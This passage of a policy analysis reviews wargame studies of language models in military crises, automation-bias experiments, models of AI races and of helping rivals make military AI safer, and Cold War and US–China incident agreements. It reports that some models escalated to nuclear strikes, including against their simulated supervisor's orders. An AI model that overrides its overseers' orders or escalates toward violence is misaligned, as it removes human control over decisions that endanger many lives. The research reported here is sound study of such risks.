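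Touchent's main finding is that language can affect whether a model launches. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. The English rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction, unrelated to war, to do all the reasoning in English. With an English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Each rate comes from only 30 runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation for differences as large as these. Most of the other models showed no such effect, mainly because they launched almost every time in any language. Touchent also tested French and Portuguese, but not Chinese or Russian.

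### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one of two earlier studies that influenced this research, used five language models to run eight invented countries. In each simulation, the same model controlled every country, and the starting point was a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. The most erratic model was the only one not trained on human feedback, a process in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer.

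This fits Payne's guess that the same kind of training made GPT-5.2 cautious when it had no deadline. Panda and Reddie say he blames the training for escalation, which is nearly the opposite of his argument. Outsiders can't settle the question because the companies don't publish enough about how they train their models.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with more than a hundred national-security experts who had played a wargame about a US–China crisis. The researchers reran the game with models in the experts' place. It had two rounds and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. How aggressive the models were depended on which model the researchers used and on whether they had it write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decision. The simulated players hardly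 responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not change their behaviour as it should have. The results were more mixed than Payne's summary of the study, which says that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

It is unclear how newer models have changed the results. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with 12 models newer than those Rivera's team used. Some of them launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. Yet nuclear use was rare in Rivera's simulations, almost universal in Payne's and rare in the answers that Jensen and colleagues collected. These differences match the rules of each exercise more closely than the age of the models. Finding a trend would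 require testing old and new models in the same game.

### When people have to decide

Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already use such systems for advice. The effect of this advice depends on who receives it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, as the Patriot crews of 2003 may have done. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

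In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people trust AI too much or too little. Their experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answer after receiving a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected participants' responses.

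The sample is large and covers all three great powers, which is rare in this field. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and nobody was in danger if they misidentified an aircraft. A later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared the general public with participants from the US Military Academy at West Point. The military group judged AI more accurately and was less prone to automation bias. This suggests that training helps, though the evidence comes from one academy in one country. According to the same paper, even a well-trained officer may have little chance to correct a flawed system if senior commanders adopt it and build their procedures around it.

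RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, studied the commanders' side of the problem with a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much the weapons did without approval, and some gave them more freedom to show resolve. At one point the machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, which is consistent with Iran's choice of the uncrewed Global Hawk as a target.

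A single game cannot show how often such things would happen, and its designers decided in advance how the imaginary weapons would behave. It is better at revealing possibilities that planners had overlooked. For example, a government that hands control to its machines to signal determination also gives up some of its ability to stop. Wong and colleagues recommended more wargames with other scenarios, and separate checks on whether each new system is likely to cause escalation.

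The studies of language models record what a model recommends, but no official has to accept or reject the recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did have to make that choice, but they were identifying aircraft, a task with a right answer. Whether to threaten an enemy has no such answer, so an officer may find it harder to notice bad advice. Jensen and colleagues list the effect of models on people's decisions among the topics that still need research.

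### What rivals could test together

Inconsistent advice is a risk for any country that uses these models. An American or Chinese staff officer could ask the same question twice and be advised to make a nuclear threat the first time and to show restraint the second, or could mention a deadline without realising how much it affects the answer. If Panda and Reddie are right about the training texts, models in Washington, Beijing and Moscow may also all tend to recommend standing firm, since they were probably trained on many of the same books. Each government might then be advised to hold out until its rival gave way.

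Researchers from rival countries could investigate this without exchanging secrets. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and the models' answers, and half of the models they tested are Chinese. A joint team could translate the scenarios into Chinese and Russian and see whether the recommendations change. It could also ask retired officers from each country the same questions, which would supply the missing human comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes a similar method that gives models the same briefings and options as people in crisis exercises.

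The team could then have officers work through a crisis with an AI adviser that sometimes makes a planted mistake. Other officers would have no adviser, for comparison, and some groups would have less time. Researchers could measure how often people catch the error and how quickly they start checking less carefully under pressure. If American and Chinese officers failed in the same way, each side would have a better idea of what could go wrong in the other's command post.

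Another experiment could build on the accidents in Payne's games. In half of the games, the side that suffers an accident could send its opponent a private message explaining it, and the researchers could record whether the opponent believes the message and holds back. They would need to let players lie, because a real government would have to consider that the message might be false. Ideally, both people and models would play. The results would provide some evidence on whether an agreed channel for reporting AI incidents would calm a crisis.

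All of these tests would use publicly available models, so a government could learn only a limited amount from them about its rival. Jensen and colleagues point out that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the model inside it and needs separate testing. Governments are unlikely to let a rival run those tests, since the results could show how to provoke or fool the system.

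## When is it worth helping a rival make its military AI safer?

Helping a rival make its military AI safer reduces the chance of an accident that could hurt both countries, but it may also give the rival better weapons. Imbrie and Kania described this trade-off for CSET. To decide whether to help, officials need a way to compare the two effects.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

Suppose there is some chance each year that the rival's military AI fails disastrously, for example by starting a battle that nobody ordered. Call this chance p without the help and q with it, and let L be the loss that the helping country would suffer. On average, the help saves that country (p − q) × L a year. Let C be the yearly cost of facing a more capable rival. Helping pays when

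(p − q) × L > C

As an invented example, if the help cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, and a disaster would do the helper 500 units of harm, the expected gain is 1% of 500, or 5 units a year. The units could be lives or money, as long as the gain and the harm from helping are measured in the same one. Helping would be worthwhile if it did the helper 3 units of harm a year, but not if it did 8.

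Most of C comes from wars that the rival might fight on purpose. Suppose such a war has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the rival's better systems would add 300 units to the helper's losses. C is then 3. If they would add 800 units, C is 8. A full estimate would also include the concessions a government makes in peacetime disputes because its rival has become stronger.

Nobody knows the real yearly chance of a disaster, so it may be more useful to calculate how much the help would have to reduce it. If a disaster would mean a loss of 500, help at a cost of 3 is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance by more than 0.6 percentage points. At a cost of 8, it would have to cut the chance by more than 1.6 points, which is most of the 2% risk. Officials can then ask whether a particular measure, such as a better way to recall a drone, could plausibly achieve that much.

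A rival also has its own reasons to avoid disasters, and it will probably have taken the easy precautions it knows about. Help therefore makes the most difference when the rival lacks the knowledge, or when a precaution mainly protects other countries. A navy may care little about a fault that occasionally sends its drones into a neighbour's waters if the neighbour bears most of the risk.

Helping a rival looks more worthwhile if the rival helps in return, because the helper's own systems also become safer and its relative strength may hardly change. Imbrie and Kania recommend seeking as much reciprocity as possible, but accept that an exchange could turn out to be one-sided.

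### Safer systems and wider use

The calculation above assumes that the rival uses its AI as much as before. But a military that trusts a system more will probably use it more. The number of accidents depends on the failure rate and the amount of use, so if the failure rate halves but use triples, accidents rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). In the invented example, the yearly chance of disaster would rise from 2% to about 3%, leaving the helper 5 units a year worse off, even before counting the harm from a more capable rival. If use only doubled, the chance of disaster would stay at 2%.

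RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". For example, China might deploy slightly safer but still unreliable systems in military roles where they could set off a crisis.

How much more a military uses a system once it is safer depends on what was limiting its use. The Soviet authorities had already rushed Petrov's satellite system into service, and American commanders had already sent Patriot batteries to war. Better software would mainly have made those systems safer, because people were relying on them anyway. But a navy might keep its autonomous submarines in harbour because they get lost. If a rival helps it fix the navigation, the submarines will go to sea, where they can have accidents that were impossible before.

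A military can use more AI and still have fewer accidents if the AI replaces something worse, such as an older program that makes more mistakes. The helper therefore has to compare the rival's whole force before and after the improvement, which is difficult to do from outside.

### Why both sides may cut corners anyway

Competition can make it rational for a rival to be careless, even if a disaster would hurt everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

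A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e and µ both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and there are no disasters. Now one team reduces its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. The cut also creates a 1% risk of disaster if this team wins, but that happens only about half the time, so the expected loss is about 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

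As both teams become less safe, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The teams stop cutting safety when it reaches 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster and neither team likelier to win than it was at the start. With n teams, safety settles at µ/(e × n), capped at 1. A third team would raise the chance of disaster to 67%. Halving the enmity between two teams would remove the risk in this version of the model.

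Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make matters worse. When each team knows its own capability, a weak team cuts safety to make up for its weakness. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points the same way, as its title makes plain. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if a rival is close behind. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when µ is 1:

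| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capability | 67% | 42% |

In the public version of the model, help is dangerous when it makes a rival stronger without making it any friendlier. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If the leader's help lets the rival cut the lead to 0.2, the leader's own safety falls to 0.4. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could reduce enmity. If the enmity also halved, to 0.25, safety would stay at 0.8.

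Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapt the model to two states developing a military technology. The better performer no longer wins automatically, because research involves luck. A state with net performance k₁ beats one with k₂ with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 98% of the time if m is 20. Races are usually more dangerous when a lead is more decisive, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

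Emery-Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about information. Two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so openness about capabilities usually makes the race safer than leaving each state to know only its own. This gives only qualified support for openness about military AI, because Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, and many military AI projects are upgrades.

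When the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's. Each state's precautions reduce its own performance, while everybody shares the benefit. This is closer to the situation of the United States, China and Russia, because all three are fielding military AI and any of them could have an accident.

In other models, the size of the gap between rivals also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Helping it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology, as the helper fears. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford's group found that a wide gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, so advice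 that suits one pair of rivals may be wrong for another.

Rivals may also keep racing because they cannot tell whether the others have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines this problem among AI firms. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did. But the firms cannot monitor one another perfectly, so the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will give up.

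All these models simplify a great deal. Military AI has no finishing line, and armed forces introduce many systems over many years. Most of the models also assume that more safety means less performance, as does *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is about a race between states for superintelligence. That assumption is reasonable for months of extra testing, but much less so for a missile's ability to recognise its target, since a missile that hits the wrong ship has also failed as a weapon. Where safety and performance go together, a military has a strong reason to improve safety on its own, and its rival should be more reluctant to help because the help would also make the weapons more effective.

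### The case of permissive action links

Advocates of cooperation often cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons that Kania used as her precedent in 2018. The United States introduced them in the early 1960s, when it kept many nuclear weapons in allied European countries and worried that someone might seize or fire one without the president's permission. The earliest were fairly simple combination locks. Later versions sit deep inside the weapon and can disable it after several wrong codes.

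The United States shared basic designs for nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962 and hoped that the Soviets would take similar precautions.

In the model, this sharing was unusually worthwhile. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so L was enormous. C was small, because a lock doesn't make a missile fly further or hit harder. It is less clear how far the sharing reduced the danger, because the Soviet leadership had its own strong reasons to keep control of its weapons and might have developed similar locks anyway.

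The United States was less willing to help China. When the Chinese government asked about the locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, reportedly because an explanation would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

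The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, including on helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. The administration did not provide the locks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power, limits what the United States can share, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. According to RAND, American policymakers also worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had tighter control over them. That would raise the overall risk, just as halving a system's failure rate leads to more failures if its use triples.

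Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that these different decisions depended a great deal on how complex the technology was. A government can pass on the idea behind a simple lock in a conversation or a speech, without revealing how its weapons work. A complex lock is part of the weapon's design, and much of the knowledge needed to build one is in the heads of experienced engineers. To share it, experts from both countries would have to work together closely, which requires trust and gives each side more chances to learn the other's secrets.

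RAND puts more weight on relationships. It argues that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped make sharing possible, while the lack of such contact hindered it with China and Pakistan. But Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States and China began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. Years of civil cooperation evidently did not create enough trust to discuss warheads.

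Three cases are too few to settle which explanation is right. The Soviet Union had a far larger arsenal than China or Pakistan, so an accident there threatened Americans more, and the law and politics also differed between the cases. Still, both explanations suggest that some AI safety measures will be much easier to share than others. It takes only a few minutes to explain why a drone should stop attacking when it loses contact with its base. Engineers helping a rival build an image-recognition program that flags results that are likely to be wrong might have to discuss its training data, its sensors and the targets it looks for.

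The network of experts who could handle such discussions is thin. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official US–China engagement on nuclear security. Experts met unofficially in July 2026 at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that the two countries opened together ten years earlier.

### What would help a rival most?

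Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas in which people have proposed that rivals cooperate on AI safety. In each, they considered four dangers. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rated the dangers as follows:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
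|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the best candidates for cooperation because they usually record what both sides already know, although governments and companies sometimes use the standard-setting process to favour their own interests. Verification comes next because it is meant to check a claim about a system without changing the system. The risk is having to reveal details of hardware or security. Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster, is riskier because a rival can use the same computers for other things.

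These ratings are expert judgements about AI research in general, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to estimate the benefits. A topic can be safe to discuss because it contains little that would prevent an accident. Military cooperation would probably be riskier in every row. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing risk by avoiding subjects that touch on national security, but two armed forces can hardly avoid them when discussing their weapons.

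The most valuable knowledge for a rival is usually a technique it can apply directly. RAND's example is training on human feedback, which can make a model follow either democratic values or Communist Party ideology and generally makes it more useful. Another example is research into what happens inside a model. Its main purpose is to check whether a system is safe, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who cannot buy the most advanced chips.

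Tests lie somewhere in the middle. RAND notes that a test of whether an AI system can help with cyberattacks could also help a developer train it to carry them out. Bucknall and colleagues add that testers often look for ways to get the best possible performance from a model, and a rival could copy these methods. By contrast, a test of whether a model produces false or biased statements would reveal few secrets. The same distinction should apply to military systems. A general method for counting false alarms gives away less than the recorded radar signals that a military uses to test its air defences.

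RAND considers it safest to talk about how organisations manage risk rather than about technical subjects. Officials could discuss when a system's behaviour should cause alarm, or what they have learned from running a safety institute. The United States might also learn from these talks, because all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of incident reporting, which gave Chinese officials practical experience that American officials lacked. RAND admits that even these discussions could have some seatbelt effect, because an organisation that manages risk better may be willing to take more risks.

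How much a state gives away by helping also depends on what the rival already knows. Bucknall and colleagues note that since 2017 American researchers on AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country. A military adviser gives away very little by explaining a published method to a rival, but more by explaining which of many published methods works on a real weapon, because learning this may have taken years of failed trials.

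### The case for refusing

A rival's doubts about its own AI may be helping to keep the peace, which gives sceptics a stronger argument against helping than the general worry that safer weapons are better weapons. If the rival's generals are unsure whether their drones will work, they have a reason not to start a war that depends on them, and help with reliability would remove that doubt.

This could cancel the whole benefit. Suppose again that help cuts the yearly chance of a disastrous accident from 2% to 1%, for a gain of 5 units, but the rival's new confidence raises the yearly chance of a deliberate war from 1% to 1.5%. If such a war would do the helper 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from war rises by 5 units, which offsets the gain. The rival would also fight better if war came.

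The main reply is that the rival may not be waiting for its systems to become reliable before it deploys them. In the race models, states use systems they know to be unsafe because they fear falling behind. Once a military has fielded a weapon, its unreliability endangers everyone and gives other states no reassurance. Little public evidence shows how much unreliability Chinese or Russian commanders will accept, so it is hard to say whether either country is holding back. The answer probably varies by system. A military might tolerate frequent mistakes in software that sorts photographs but refuse to deploy an armed submarine that sometimes ignores orders.

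Another reply is that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts part of this but argues that even a few months' lead could be an important advantage, especially if progress in AI speeds up. The reply is also weaker than it looks, because independent discovery reduces the benefit of helping as well as the cost. If the rival would have found a safety technique on its own after six months, help brings only six months of lower risk. In the earlier example, if the gain and the cost were both halved, the gain would fall from 5 to 2.5 and the cost from 3 to 1.5 or from 8 to 4, so the decision would be the same in either case.

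A helper could instead ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping to it. When being ahead is very valuable, however, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. A state that has almost caught up has little reason to stop competing, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share discoveries in return for a promise. With military AI, it is also difficult to check that the rival has given the technology up.

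The safest help gives people more control over a weapon without making it more effective. A reliable way to call off an attack comes closer to this than better target recognition does. Even such help can still be risky. In the Pakistani case, American officials feared that the locks would encourage a more dangerous posture, even though the locks would not have improved the weapons.

Sceptics may also object that advocates can justify almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. If an accident could lead to a nuclear war that does 100,000 units of harm, cutting the yearly chance of that war by 0.01 percentage points is worth 10 units, which is more than either of the costs in the first example. But a deliberate war could also become nuclear, so the sceptics' estimate of C would have to rise for the same reason. The size of the disaster then favours neither side, and the decision depends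 on whether the help reduces the chance of an accidental nuclear war by more than it raises the chance of a deliberate one.

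## What did earlier agreements between rival militaries achieve?

Rivals weighed the danger of accidents against military advantage long before AI. From 1963 on, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements to keep an accident or a misread move from starting a war. The United States and China began trying to do the same in 1998. The agreements with the Soviet Union worked fairly well for decades, especially at sea, but those with China did badly in the crises they were meant for, partly because the Chinese government did not want what they offered.

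### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, a message between the Kremlin and the White House could take hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to install a direct link for emergencies. According to Marshall's thesis on these agreements at St Petersburg State University, the first hotline carried only typed messages, which each side sent in its own language for translators at the other end. Fire and deep-sea trawling damaged the cable, and a Finnish farmer once uncovered it, so operators sometimes had to fall back on radio. A satellite link followed in 1978.

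A hotline helps only when a government wants to reassure its rival. The United States used its hotline with the Soviet Union during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war. In October 1973, however, the United States put its forces around the world on a higher alert and did not use the hotline to explain why, because American leaders wanted Soviet leaders to notice and worry.

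In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff exchange routine notices, such as those of coming missile tests, and since 2013 they have also been able to pass messages about cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 President Obama warned President Putin about Russian interference in the American election. War on the Rocks says he used the hotline, but press reports at the time said the message went through the centres. The White House later said it had seen no rise in cyberattacks aimed at disrupting the vote on election day. By then, emails stolen by Russian hackers had been appearing online for months, and outsiders cannot tell whether the warning changed anything.

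The centres have a practical advantage over an emergency line because people use them all the time. Under New START, the treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Staff who handle ordinary messages all year know that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like.

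### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Soviet navy grew quickly in the 1960s, and its ships and aircraft began to follow American ones around the world. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. The next year a Soviet bomber flew low over the aircraft carrier *Essex*, turned for another pass and crashed into the sea, killing its crew (Chai 2003, *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*).

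The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet government accepted in 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement in only two nine-day sessions, with little political attention. The Soviet side had its own reason to want rules, because its officials apparently feared that their young and inexperienced naval officers might rashly set off a confrontation between the superpowers (McKinney 2019, reviewing a history by David Winkler, the leading scholar of the agreement).

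According to the Federation of American Scientists, the rules require ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when they watch each other. Crews may not stage mock attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must approach ships with the "greatest caution and prudence" and may not perform aerobatics over them. Ships that manoeuvre close together use agreed signals, and each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger shipping or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

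The negotiators never agreed on a safe distance. Soviet officials wanted fixed distances, while the US Navy wanted general standards of conduct that left the judgement to captains. The Soviet side conceded on condition that it could return to the question, and Russian officials were still raising it in 2016 and 2017, according to an article by Moss, of the US Naval War College, for the U.S. Naval Institute.

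The agreement has no inspectors and no penalties. A navy that objects to something complains through its naval attaché, the officer who represents it at the embassy, and the two navies review the year's incidents at an annual meeting. Before the first meeting, in Washington in 1973, the American admiral John Weinel ordered his delegation not to seek secrets and to be completely honest. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), an airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and Weinel told his counterpart that the Americans were still searching it. The Soviet admiral seemed satisfied and spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel as an honest man.

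Complaints changed behaviour on both sides. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the yearly meeting, "those practices stopped". He added that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Winkler (2022) quotes both remarks in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. At one meeting in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said he would be punished. The admiral could say so because the papers, for which the Pentagon had a "For US-USSR Eyes Only" stamp, stayed between the two navies.

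### Was it the agreement or détente?

Incidents became rarer after 1972, but the figures are poor. Winkler's book lists some 250 adversarial encounters from 1945 to 1972, or about nine a year, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, though the list combines fatal shoot-downs with lesser clashes. The evidence for the later years is mostly testimony. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and Winkler writes that they dropped substantially in the first decade. Nobody can say how large the drop was without a yearly count that uses the same definition before and after 1972.

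New technology had also removed some of the danger before the agreement. In the 1950s, American aircraft often flew near or over Soviet territory to find radars, and more than 100 airmen died in clashes during that period. McKinney notes that satellites took over much of this work from 1960.

Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the early 1970s, explains the agreement's timing. During the first round of talks, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit Moscow, which gave the negotiators a deadline. The governments signed the agreement at that summit, alongside the much more famous treaties on nuclear arms.

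The two navies' behaviour did not become much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, though for a few weeks it looked as though it might, which suggests that détente was not what had restrained them. In April 1980 the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the *Harlan County*, an American ship watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the Soviets might then claim the Americans had breached the agreement, and that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress anyway. The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later and declined only the more lavish entertainment.

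The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and the Soviet navy tried to obstruct the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the channel set up by the agreement, and the Pacific Fleet's commander said that the harassment then stopped. The Soviet officers were conciliatory at the next yearly meeting. In 1985, after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany, the US defense secretary postponed that year's meeting, but only for six months.

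Meanwhile the US and Soviet fleets were meeting more often, because the United States had adopted a more aggressive naval strategy. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that the fleets still behaved correctly and professionally, with small exceptions, and that the naval channel changed their behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did. At one stage this channel was the only direct contact between the two militaries.

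So détente probably led to the agreement, and the agreement probably helped to restrain the fleets after détente ended. Other causes may have contributed, such as the growing experience of Soviet officers and the end of the Vietnam War, which had brought the two navies close together. McKinney also criticises Winkler for relying almost entirely on American sources. Soviet officers may have thought the Americans were usually at fault, and may have had reasons for behaving well that no American witness knew about. One American delegate suspected that they were motivated by pride, since the agreement gave the Soviet navy a relationship with the US Navy that the other Soviet services did not have.

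The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not help when governments wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage that the Soviet government disputed, and two Soviet warships rammed them. The agreement covered only the high seas, so its rules did not clearly apply. The yearly meeting held under the agreement was still useful. A Soviet admiral complained at the meeting that such operations were needlessly provocative. The American admiral agreed and recommended backing off. In September 1989 the Soviet Union formally accepted the right of passage, and the United States in effect stopped asserting it there.

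The two governments also signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* in Moscow in June 1989. It covers dangers on land and in the air as well, including lasers that could injure people, and bans interference with the other side's command networks if this could hurt someone or damage equipment.

Tensions with Russia since 2014 have put more strain on the old rules. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the U.S. destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. The two navies still met in Moscow in May 2021, after missing a year because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*. Other NATO members are less well covered by such agreements. A European Leadership Network study, summarised by Russia Matters, found only 12 agreements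 on incidents at sea and four on dangerous military activities between Russia and NATO countries, with gaps that left many incidents unregulated.

### The agreements with China

In October 1994 an American aircraft tracked a Chinese nuclear submarine in the Yellow Sea for days, and China sent fighters to intercept it. Chai notes that the two sides did not communicate at all. They reached their first agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in January 1998. It provided for yearly meetings on safety at sea, much like those with the Soviets, but had no signalling system and few detailed rules. The Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded too much like the Cold War.

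The US and China added the missing rules in 2014 and 2015. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including the American and Chinese navies, endorsed a shared code of signals for unplanned encounters. That November, the two countries' defence ministers signed a memorandum with rules for meetings between ships, including the old ban on aiming weapons in mock attacks. They added rules for meetings between aircraft in 2015. According to another article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the two countries now had, on paper, nearly everything that had worked with Moscow.

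For emergencies, the United States and China had a hotline between their capitals and, from 2008, a telephone link between their defence ministries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews how these lines have performed. Calls on the hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan in April 2001.

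The 1998 agreement did little to prevent that collision. Washington had formally complained about close passes the previous December, but the fighters kept coming close. The agreement also did not help free the American crew. The American ambassador negotiated their release with the foreign ministry, and he had to send a letter that said twice that the United States was "very sorry". The two militaries held a special meeting under the agreement that September to discuss how to avoid another collision.

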